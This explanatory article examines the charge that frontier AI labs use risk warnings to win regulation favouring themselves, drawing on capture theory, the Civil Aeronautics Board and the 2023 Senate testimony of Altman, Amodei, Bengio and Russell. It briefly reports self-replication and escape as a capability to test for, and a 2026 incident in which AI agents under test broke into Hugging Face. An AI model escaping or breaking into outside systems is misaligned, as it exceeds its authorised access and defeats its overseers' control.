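# AI risk warnings and the charge of regulatory capture

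## Regulatory capture and the terms of the dispute

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry bends regulation to its own benefit by influencing lawmakers or the agency that enforces the law. Economists, historians and political scientists developed the idea during the twentieth century, mostly from American cases such as railways, trucking, broadcasting and airlines. Since 2023 critics have applied it to the largest artificial intelligence companies. That year, executives of those companies told the US Congress that their technology could do serious harm and that government should regulate it. Open-source advocates, venture investors and some researchers responded that talk of catastrophe helps the biggest companies win rules that shut out their rivals.

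People use the word "capture" loosely in this argument. Li (2023), in *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, distinguishes a casual use, meaning any regulation that benefits an industry rather than the public, from an analytical one, and adds that social scientists have struggled to identify how capture begins and lasts. A critic who shows that a regulation benefits AI companies rather than the public may therefore have done very little to establish capture in the analytical sense.

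### Why an industry might want regulation

The modern argument dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler proposed in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it is designed and operated mainly for their benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler starts from the state's power to coerce, which firms lack. An industry can ask the state to use that power in four ways: to give it cash, to control the entry of rivals, to hold back substitutes or encourage complements, and to fix prices.

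A cash subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it, while a barrier to entry leaves the gain with the incumbents, the firms already in the market. Stigler estimated that American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year. The industry would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash, he argued, if refiners had not had to split it with every new entrant. From this, he hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. One of his examples was interstate trucking, where the number of federally licensed carriers fell steadily while freight grew immensely and applicants filed more than 5,000 requests for new certificates a year.

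Later retellings of the article tend to omit Stigler's qualification that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government allocated oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. So even on Stigler's account, large firms do not simply dictate the rules that protect an industry.

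The theory also struggles to explain why many industries fight regulation. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, acknowledges that such cases are too numerous to ignore and that economists still lack a good theory of when regulation begins or ends. Firms do sometimes ask for rules, and ProMarket (2022) cites Facebook's requests for regulation and Hewlett Packard's push for stricter environmental controls as a way to raise its rivals' costs. A company's support for a rule is therefore a reason for closer scrutiny, but its opposition doesn't show that it is acting in the public interest.

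### What counts as evidence of capture

Stigler inferred who intended a law's benefits from who received them, writing in a later note that analysts should deduce a law's truly intended effects from its actual ones. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) quote that sentence and trace much bad research to it. They cite the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners, and for organisations that represent them, will nearly always succeed.

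Carpenter and Moss define capture much more strictly, as regulation being repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An analyst who alleges capture should do three things: offer an account of the public interest that others could contest, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry knowingly acted to bring about the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, because it could also benefit by coincidence, by mistake, or from a rule that serves the public. Showing motive is not enough either. Carpenter and Moss admit that this standard may lead them to miss real cases, but they judge over-diagnosis to be by far the more common error.

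A charge of regulatory capture can rest on little evidence. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers treated the refusal as a favour to established broadcasters. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that two contributors to their volume re-examined the record and found essentially no evidence of improper influence. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

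Firms can influence regulators without striking a bargain. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews models in which firms sway regulators through the information they supply, "revolving doors" between agency and industry, and coercive pressure. In the 2014 volume, the legal scholar James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators absorb an industry's outlook so thoroughly that they believe advancing its agenda serves the public. These mechanisms matter for AI because the companies that build the systems know the most about them. But a regulator's reliance on industry knowledge is, by itself, weak evidence of capture. In Moss and Carpenter's summary of work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, a regulator of a complex field may have to rely on firms for information, and the result can look like favouritism while still being better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

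Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter distinguish by whether the rule is still worth having. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss that capture causes, and *η* the minimum net benefit that makes the rule worth having. Capture is strong when *B* − *K* − *C* < *η*, and the public would then do better to scrap or replace the rule. Otherwise capture is weak, and the rule is worse than it could be but still worth keeping. For example, if *B* were 100, *K* 40 and *η* 10, capture would be weak as long as the loss was no more than 50. Proving that an AI company has bent a safety rule in its favour therefore does not by itself prove that the rule should be scrapped or replaced.

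Capture can also reduce regulation, when firms use the same influence to weaken rules or limit their enforcement. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and think it has probably become the more common form. The charge can therefore apply as much to an AI company that quietly lobbies to weaken a safety bill as to one that calls for licensing.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

As a government official reviewing proposed regulations, the economist Bruce Yandle was puzzled that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and occasionally feared he would get rid of them. His 1983 *Bootleggers and Baptists* tried to explain why. The title refers to supporters of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers wanted them because closed liquor stores sent customers to illegal sellers. Regulators were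 content with a law that was easy to administer.

Sixteen years after his first essay, Yandle wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that the Baptists supply the public justification, while the bootleggers, who are "simply in it for the money", spend money to win political support. Neither moral appeal nor campaign money is enough alone. The bootleggers care about the details of the rule. They would back a ban on Sunday sales but would gain nothing from a ban on Sunday drinking, because they want to reduce competition, not drinking.

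His examples come from environmental law. The 1977 Clean Air Act required expensive scrubbers, which clean exhaust gases, at every new coal-fired power plant, including those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did eastern high-sulphur coal interests, because western coal lost the advantage of being cleaner. In the early 1990s, logging restrictions to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest. Lumber prices soared, and although the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, its first-quarter earnings rose 81 percent to $86.6 million.

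In this account, the Baptists can be entirely sincere, and they can also be right. Whether the owls needed the forest did not depend on Weyerhaeuser's earnings. Yandle disliked most such rules, but he was describing how a coalition wins, which is a separate question from whether its cause has merit.

He did notice a variant in which the same group plays both roles. During the debate over the 1997 Kyoto protocol on greenhouse gases, he wrote, bootleggers began to appear in "Baptist costumes". American corn growers who wanted to keep a subsidy for ethanol fuel presented ethanol as a remedy for global warming. Critics of the AI companies allege something similar, that the firms warning of the danger are also the ones that gain.

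### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The favourite historical example in this literature is the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which regulated American airlines from 1938 until Congress deregulated them in 1978. In a September column, The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the commentator Erick Erickson compared AI companies to the airlines, which he said had captured a board that "in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier" (an airline with the right to fly the major interstate routes).

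The factual part is well supported. After 1938 an airline needed a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" from the board to fly a scheduled route, according to *About the Non-Skeds*, a history hosted by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, and the board also had to approve fares and mergers. Stigler wrote in 1971 that the board had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, a 1970s paper from a think tank that favoured deregulation, counts 79 applications for trunk certificates since 1950 and no grants. In *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (1975), the economist William Jordan found considerable evidence that the board had shielded existing airlines from new competitors and let them charge domestic fares as much as 50 to 100 percent higher than they otherwise could have.

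New airlines could still enter the market, but not as trunk carriers. The same Heritage Foundation paper counts 86 airlines that had joined since 1938, and the certificated firms that Jordan describes included local service airlines as well as trunk carriers.

Erickson's other assertion, that the airlines did this to the board, is much harder to establish. Carpenter and Moss call the CAB probably the closest American approach to a fully demonstrated case of capture. At Senate hearings in 1975, a Justice Department antitrust official blamed the agency's broad discretion and said regulators had generally used such discretion to favour the firms they regulated. Yet on the last of their standards, action and intent by the industry, Carpenter and Moss conclude that "the proof remains elusive". Individual airlines certainly tried to block rivals. The World Airline Historical Society's *40 Years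 of Airline Deregulation* records that carriers appealed route awards to protect their profitable routes, and that cases dragged on for months or years. Those appeals show that firms defended particular routes, but not that they produced the board's policy over four decades. The board had its own reasons for protecting airlines, which nobody had to disguise. It wanted to keep weaker airlines solvent, and Congress had set it up in the belief that a young industry needed protection and subsidy to grow, as FindLaw (1998) recounts.

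### Labs, licences and thresholds

In the AI dispute, the incumbents are the *frontier labs*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They mostly sell access to models that run on computers they control. Their rivals include developers of *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot take it back or supervise its use.

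*Licensing* means that a developer must have government permission before it trains or releases certain models. It is the nearest equivalent to the CAB's certificate, which is why critics of the labs tend to draw the airline comparison. A *compute threshold* is a cut-off above which a rule applies, measured in the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Lawmakers can use one to determine which developers need a licence or have a lighter duty, such as publishing a safety plan. A high threshold may cover only a handful of rich companies, while a low one also covers the firms trying to catch up with them.

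An *independent advocate* campaigns for action on AI risk and is not employed by a frontier lab, though some have funding or personal ties to one. In Yandle's terms, these advocates could be the Baptists. A *credibility spillover* occurs when people stop listening to independent advocates because they distrust the labs.

Dickinson (2026) applies capture theory directly to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that laws written for one new technology tend to entrench incumbents, because a few large companies gain a lot from shaping such a law while its costs are spread thinly over everyone else. He would rather rely on the general law of fraud, contract and injury. Yandle similarly preferred judge-made law, arguing that industries with national markets cannot build cartels around it. Carpenter and Moss would acknowledge the risk of capture but resist this remedy, since a rule that incumbents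 have shaped in their favor may still do more good than no rule.

### Effect, intent and pretext

The charge against the frontier labs bundles three claims:

1. *The effect claim:* a given rule would favour incumbents, whatever anyone's motives.
2. *The intent claim:* frontier labs support the rule because it would favour them.
3. *The pretext claim:* the labs' risk warnings are insincere or inflated, and serve as cover for that aim.

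Suppose a legislature is considering a licence that would cost every developer above some compute threshold $10 million a year. A lab with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up with $20 million in the bank would run out of money within two years. The effect claim is true of this bill. But if the lab's executives support it purely because they fear what the models could do, and would support it just as firmly if it cost them more than their rivals, the other two claims are false. Such cases are common in ordinary regulation. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that drug-safety testing and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 fall harder on small firms, even if the rules do good on balance.

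AI executives might fear their models and also back a bill to regulate them because they expect it to reduce competition. If legislators exempt small developers before the vote, only the big labs bear the cost. The executives' warnings would then have been honest even though they also intended to limit competition, and the charge of regulatory capture would be right about their intent but wrong about the bill's effect.

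The pretext claim is less independent than the other two because, in its full form, it includes the intent claim, since a pretext must hide some other aim. Its factual core, that the warnings are insincere or inflated, can be true even if both other claims are false. For example, a lab might exaggerate the danger of its products to make them look powerful to investors, while lobbying against the licence and gaining nothing from it.

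Each claim also needs its own evidence. Compliance costs and market shares are evidence about effect. Lobbying records are evidence about intent, especially a lab's position on versions of a rule that would hurt it. For pretext, the useful comparison is between what executives say in public and what they say and do in private. None of this settles whether the danger is real, because a lab could exaggerate a risk that turns out to be real or warn in good faith about one that never arrives.

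## What lab executives told Congress in 2023

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture often point to 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, recommended licensing to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, called the hearing the first in a series intended to write the rules of AI. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers nearly three hours of sworn testimony.

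Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Marcus had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic of systems like ChatGPT. No witness represented a start-up or an open-weight developer, though Stability AI, known for its open models, sent a letter for the record. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

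### Altman's licence

Altman spent most of his opening statement on OpenAI's existing products and said their benefits vastly outweighed their risks. He then said government intervention would be critical for the more powerful models to come. As an example, he suggested that the US might combine licensing with testing for the development and release of models "above a threshold of capabilities".

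Altman became firmer under questioning. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for this. He agreed that a dedicated agency should issue the licences and have the power to withdraw one, and so put a company out of business.

He was most specific with John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who asked each witness which two or three rules they would make as king or queen for a day. Altman gave three:

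1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". It could take the licence away, and it would enforce safety standards.
2. Those standards would centre on dangerous capabilities. Before deployment, a model would have to pass specific tests, for example of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
3. Independent experts, from outside both the company and the agency, would audit whether models met the standards.

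Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer these rules himself. Altman said, to laughter, that he loved his current job, and offered to recommend people who were qualified. He had just promised Kennedy's office a long list of further tests, and later in the hearing he said OpenAI wanted to build on the standards it had developed for GPT-4, then its newest model. Of everything he said that morning, these statements come closest to the influence through information that Dal Bó describes. But few people outside the labs knew how to test such models in 2023, so a senator who wanted a list would have had to ask someone like Altman.

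Mazie Hirono of Hawaii said she could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology. Altman replied that he did not want licences for what current models could do. He was thinking of the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all kinds of mental work, which he said might take a long time.

Jon Ossoff then asked Altman to define what a law would cover. Altman first said it should exempt smaller companies, researchers working at a smaller scale, and open-source models, the term most speakers at the hearings used for open-weight models. He said the easiest line to draw would be a compute threshold, which lawmakers would have to adjust over time, for instance by lowering it as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. When Ossoff pressed him for examples,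 he suggested models that can change a person's beliefs or behaviour, and models that could help create novel biological agents.

Altman's persuasion example fits badly with his answer to Hirono. Earlier that morning he had told Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, that these models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year. A licensing threshold based on persuasion might have covered GPT-4 immediately. He was improvising and had asked to answer in writing instead, so it would be unfair to treat the example as a considered proposal. Still, his exemption for current models depended on a definition that nobody had written.

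### What Marcus and Montgomery wanted

Marcus also wanted outside approval before release, telling Kennedy that AI needed a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for new medicines. He asked for a nimble agency that would monitor systems after release and could recall them, and for public funding of AI safety research. He told Hirono that a developer seeking a licence should have to present scientifically qualified outside reviewers with a "safety case", an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms. He told Durbin that the country probably needed a Cabinet-level body for AI.

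Gary Marcus, a critic of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the same senators for much the same kind of regime as Altman did. In his opening statement, Marcus asked why anyone should trust the big technology companies when so much money was at stake. He also complained that OpenAI, founded to benefit humanity free of financial pressure, had become largely beholden to Microsoft. A person can therefore want AI developers to seek permission without hoping to profit from it, and Altman's support for the idea is not, by itself, evidence that he meant it to benefit OpenAI.

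Marcus and Altman differed on which systems the rule should cover. Marcus worried about products that reach about 100 million people without external review. He was willing to let developers release a system to one million or even ten million people, so that problems would surface while there was still time to act. His rule would have applied immediately to ChatGPT, but not to most small firms until their products reached a mass market. Altman's would have applied only once there was a more capable model.

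The witnesses also differed on disclosing training data. Marcus complained that outsiders did not know what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, and he called transparency about data absolutely critical. Montgomery included disclosure of training data in her answer to Kennedy, but Altman did not include it in his. An omission from an impromptu list of three is weak evidence of intent, but it is better evidence than the licensing proposal, because a disclosure rule would have hurt OpenAI immediately.

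Montgomery said IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, with the strictest rules where a use could do the most harm. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine, and assess the impact of high-risk systems. She thought the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, took the right approach, including its outright bans on some uses. When Graham asked whether the US should have an agency to regulate the technology, she said she didn't think so, and that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. She later agreed with Cory Booker that Congress could look at a specialised agency, but insisted that existing regulators had the authority to start work.

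A sceptic could make the same charge against IBM that critics have made against OpenAI. IBM sold AI to other businesses and had no consumer chatbot to defend. Montgomery recommended that companies appoint a lead AI ethics official and set up an ethics board, and she told the senators IBM had already done both. This illustrates Roger Noll's objection that anyone who looks for a winner from regulation will find one.

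### Concentration and capture in the hearing room

Booker worried that so few companies controlled so much of the market, noting that Microsoft backed OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic. Altman answered that many people would develop models, and he praised the open-source community, but he expected only a relatively small number of providers at the leading edge. When Booker asked whether that was dangerous, Altman said it had both benefits and dangers. Fewer leading developers would be easier to watch closely, he said, but there should be enough of them to give consumers a choice.

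A critic can reasonably object when the head of a leading company tells a senator that it helps to have few leading companies. But Altman attributed the small number to the cost of training. When Booker returned to the subject, Altman called for "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors" and said any new rules should preserve start-ups that create their own models.

Booker doubted that a technology so expensive to build could democratise anything. Altman replied by pointing to the companies building products on OpenAI's API, the paid service through which programmers send requests to its models. He was describing wide use of AI, which is weak evidence that it would spread power, because all of those companies rely on OpenAI as a supplier.

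Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who had already decided that Congress needed a new agency, asked what could go wrong with one. Altman said the US might slow its own industry so much that China or another country got ahead, and that regulators might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". Critics accuse Altman himself of exploiting this advantage over smaller companies. He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, but he did not propose exempting small developers completely, since even a smaller model can cause great harm.

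Marcus said he agreed with everything Altman had just said, and added the risk of "regulatory capture." He described a regulator that appears to act but has no real effect except to impose a burden that keeps small companies out.

Hawley was more pessimistic, saying that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and he suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Altman seemed puzzled because he thought people already could, but he said clearer consumer protection laws would definitely be a good thing. He had earlier told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. He did not propose a specific form of liability, and told Durbin he didn't yet know what the right framework was.

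Hawley also asked about an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman rejected a pause of fixed length and argued instead for audits and safety standards that a model must meet before training. His answer is weak evidence for the intent claim. A pause could hold up OpenAI's next model in a way that licensing would not, but Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and did not plan to in the next six months, so a pause of that length would have had little effect on the company. Montgomery and Blumenthal also opposed a pause, and Marcus, who had signed the letter, agreed with Booker that one was unrealistic.

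The hearing offers two small pieces of evidence against the claim that the warnings were a pretext. Near the end, Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, said that Altman's sincerity in talking about his fears was physically apparent in a way that television did not convey. This is only one man's impression, although Marcus is a critic. The other piece of evidence comes from the start of the questions, when Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. He said that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world" only after Marcus pointed out that he had not named his worst fear. If Altman had come to frighten senators into passing a law, he would hardly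 have needed that prompt.

### The first accusations

Later in May, Altman and two co-authors published a statement about governing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They thought it was important to let companies and open-source projects develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without the regulation they proposed, "including burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They wrote that the risks of existing systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies.

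Critics attacked this passage at once, for different reasons. The next day, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson wrote in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation* (2023) that Altman was asking governments to help him and his backers keep a corner on the market for text-generating AI. She also called his agenda anti-regulatory, and read the passage as a claim that AI and software are not products. The blog Jabberwocking argued that superintelligence was perhaps 20 years away, so Altman's approach of regulating nothing else would leave all of OpenAI's profitable current work alone, which amounted to "no effective regulation at all".

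These two accusations need different evidence. If Jabberwocking was right, the proposal would have restricted no one for many years, and the fault was closer to corrosive capture, which keeps rules weak. Bryson's charge that Altman wanted help in holding on to a market requires a rule that stops rivals. Both could be true only if the rule spared OpenAI's current products and then restricted its future competitors. The passage she quoted does not show that, since it would also exempt any rival below the threshold.

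The transcript better supports Jabberwocking's view. Altman told Hirono under oath that licensing was not for current models. He even seems to have moved toward less regulation on audits. When Blumenthal proposed independent testing labs and something like nutrition labels for AI at the hearing, Altman called it a great idea and said independent audits were very important. A few days later, he and his co-authors wrote that most developers should not have to bear burdens such as compulsory audits.

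Altman had already described the exemption for small developers to Ossoff and again to Welch on 16 May, before either post appeared, so it was not a retreat under criticism. OpenAI has since said again that frontier safety rules should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to start-ups. By 2025, however, Altman was arguing before another Senate committee against requiring government approval before release.

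The exemption weakens the effect claim but does not refute it. Under Altman's plan, a start-up would not need a licence while its models were weak, but would need one once they could compete with OpenAI's best. Whether that is a barrier or a sensible precaution depends on how much the licence costs and whether models at that level are dangerous, and nobody at the hearing discussed the cost.

The most damaging evidence about Altman's attitude to new competitors is an email that became public only in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against him. Altman sent it to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, seven months before the hearing (Willison, 2026). He wanted to release a small open language model soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". "Stability" is presumably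 Stability AI, which later wrote to the subcommittee. The email casts some doubt on his concern for start-ups. But it does not show why he asked for licensing, because he planned to hold competitors back by giving a model away, which is close to the opposite.

### Amodei, Bengio and Russell

The subcommittee met again on 25 July 2023. By then Altman and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had both signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Blumenthal now listed a licensing regime for high-risk AI development among the ideas gaining support in both parties. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024). Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a lightly edited version, appeared online four days after the hearing.

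Amodei, who had worked at OpenAI, testified with two academics. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal was a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had spent most of the previous decade working on how to keep control of machines more capable than people.

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) opens by introducing Anthropic as a public benefit corporation that aims to lead by example on safety. At the hearing, Amodei gave a much more specific warning than Altman had. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. He said that some steps in making a bioweapon require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks, and that current AI tools could fill in some of these steps, though incompletely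 and unreliably. Extrapolating two or three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them.

He made three recommendations. The US should secure the supply chain for AI, from chip-making equipment to the models stored on companies' servers. New models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before public release, including tests by third parties and by national security experts in government. Congress should fund research on how to test models, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National AI Research Resource, a programme meant to help more researchers study AI. He warned that without good measurement, the rest of the system would be a rubber stamp.

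Amodei did not use the word "licence" in his opening statement, but a system in which government testers can stop a model's release is a form of licensing.

Bengio asked for licences for individuals as well as organisations, with standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm. He also wanted independent audits and restrictions on systems that pose unacceptable risks. He guessed that the right regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100. He went further on open models than Altman had. Training a large model might cost $100 million, he said, but once a company has published it, anyone can cheaply adapt it for something like a disinformation campaign. He proposed an immediate stop to releases of large pretrained models, and he thought governments could manage this because so few companies could build them.

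Russell supported third-party testing, licensing, a national agency and an international body. He also said regulators should force a company to recall any system that broke a rule, for instance by defaming a real person or helping terrorists build a biological weapon, until the company could show that it would never happen again. Russell accepted that this could put a company out of business, and he thought the threat would push developers to understand how their systems work. He said the difficulty of preventing such behaviour was no excuse. In 2023 chatbots regularly made false statements about real people, as Marcus had told the senators in May, so the largest providers would probably have faced the first recalls.

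None of the three opening statements proposed an exemption for start-ups or small developers, though Altman had volunteered one two months earlier. Tech Trenches' *Dario Altman*, a 2026 commentary that mocks both executives, quotes Amodei as telling the Senate that open-source models were going down "a very dangerous path". Anthropic does not publish its models' parameters, so Amodei was also warning about a rival way of doing business. Bengio, who worked at a university, gave the same warning and proposed a stricter remedy. That does not rule out self-interest on Amodei's part, but it means the argument against open release doesn't depend on his motives.

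Extinction and loss of control took up far more of this hearing than the last. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, was meant to collect a handful of quotes on the subject, but its compiler was surprised by how many there were. Russell and Bengio spoke at length about machines that people might fail to control, while Amodei concentrated on biology.

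Hawley was more interested in who owned the companies. He cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 percent, and that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI approached 49 percent. Amodei said the Google figures sounded broadly correct. He added that Google controlled no board seats and that the relationship mainly concerned the computing hardware Anthropic needed to train its models. Hawley feared a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and behaved like governments.

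Blumenthal still wanted an agency, but he said that agencies often become captive to the industries they regulate and that this one was too important to let that happen. As a check, he proposed letting private citizens sue. He asked the witnesses to endorse the idea and noted for the record that he saw heads nodding. If Amodei nodded, he was agreeing to a measure that would expose his own company to lawsuits whether or not the agency did its job.

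## Who says the risk warnings serve the labs

By the time Amodei testified in July 2023, investors, open-source researchers and critics of corporate power were already arguing that the labs' warnings served the labs. The investors wanted almost no regulation of AI, the researchers mainly wanted to keep open-weight models legal, and the critics of corporate power wanted stricter rules than the labs had asked for. Some accusers said only that licensing would favour the incumbents, while others said the executives knew this and were exaggerating the danger to gain that advantage.

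### Investors

The best-known version is *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), which Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published three weeks after Altman's testimony. It borrows Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers. His Baptists believe that AI threatens humanity's existence, and he grants that they are honest ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source developers.

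That combines the effect claim and the intent claim. Andreessen wavers on the pretext claim. He calls the Baptists honest, but then says that anyone who draws a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. He thinks people who build AI and also warn about it are boasting, and quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. If so, the builders exaggerate the danger out of vanity, not to win a licence.

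Andreessen offers little evidence. In Yandle's examples the Baptists usually get the law they wanted, but Andreessen says the bootleggers win and the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong. His example is the Dodd-Frank banking reforms, which he says the big banks co-opted. His evidence is that the banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008 are now much larger, but banks can grow for many reasons, and he does not say what they did to the bill. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed one of Andreessen's links for people paid to attack AI. It led to a Stanford project that had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

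Andreessen acknowledges that impugning people's motives isn't enough, and he also argues that AI cannot decide to kill anyone because it is not alive and has no goals. The capture charge doesn't depend on that argument, since his bootleggers could be just as cynical if the danger were real.

Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Andreessen wanted big AI companies to build as fast and aggressively as they liked, so long as they did not achieve regulatory capture. This would suit his firm, which invests in technology companies. The newsletter Disconnect sarcastically pointed out that his optimism would also raise the value of AI companies in the short term.

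His colleague Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, made a narrower case to a Senate forum on 6 December 2023. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, complained of "AI doomerism" that offered little or no data, and predicted that licensing would lead to rules that "incumbent behemoths will exploit", sidelining start-ups. He makes the effect claim and calls the warnings unsubstantiated, but he does not accuse anyone of issuing them in bad faith. Casado did not meet his own standard of evidence when he told the senators that the industry had recently "solved" the black-box problem, which is that nobody can fully explain how AI models reach their conclusions. Researchers had made some progress by 2023 but were nowhere near solving it.

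Bill Gurley, another venture investor, said in a talk that Fortune (2023) covered that September that incumbents were spreading a negative message about open source "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". A remark by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gives this some support. Earlier that year, explaining why the company no longer shared its research openly, he said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected it to become the main reason in time (also quoted in Fortune). Sutskever was talking about OpenAI's own secrecy, not about a law to bind others, so his remark doesn't prove Gurley's point. It does show that competition and safety could both push a lab toward the same policy.

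### Open-source researchers

The most careful version of the effect claim came from Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI systems with free courses and software. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was answering a white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licensing their developers. He noted that many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors. His argument does not depend on those connections, and it doesn't assume that the danger is imaginary either:

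1. A powerful AI model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm.
2. A regulator that wants such a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. People inside the company would still have the full model and all the power that comes with it.
4. If AI becomes as powerful as the warnings suggest, this difference in power could destroy society, because everyone else would have to steal a model or train their own.

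Howard thinks licensing makes this worse because a newcomer would need permission to build a model as good as the best existing one. The licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world, which would make it an obvious target for capture.

Howard's argument is in some tension with his claim that controls on AI cannot work, because people can copy models easily and train new ones by pooling home computers. If that is right, a licence would protect the incumbents less than he fears. He could answer that a licence would stop only the law-abiding, which would be the worst outcome.

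Howard wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models do harm only when used, so governments should regulate uses. An incident in July 2026 weakened that premise. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Even if testing counts as use, as Howard might argue, a law limited to products and their applications would not have covered the test.

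In a post on 29 October 2023, reproduced by DailyAI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry" through massive corporate lobbying. He was replying to Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and said that Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists. In Yandle's terms, he was treating the three executives as bootleggers and the three scientists as Baptists. LeCun thought the scientists' fears preposterous but did not accuse them of profiting from their warnings.

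The post makes the effect and intent claims. LeCun came closer to the pretext claim when he warned of capture "under the guise of AI safety", in comments reported in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. But in the same comments he blamed the labs' calls for regulation on a "superiority complex", a belief that only they could develop AI safely. If he is right about that, the executives are arrogant but sincere, and they have no need to invent the danger.

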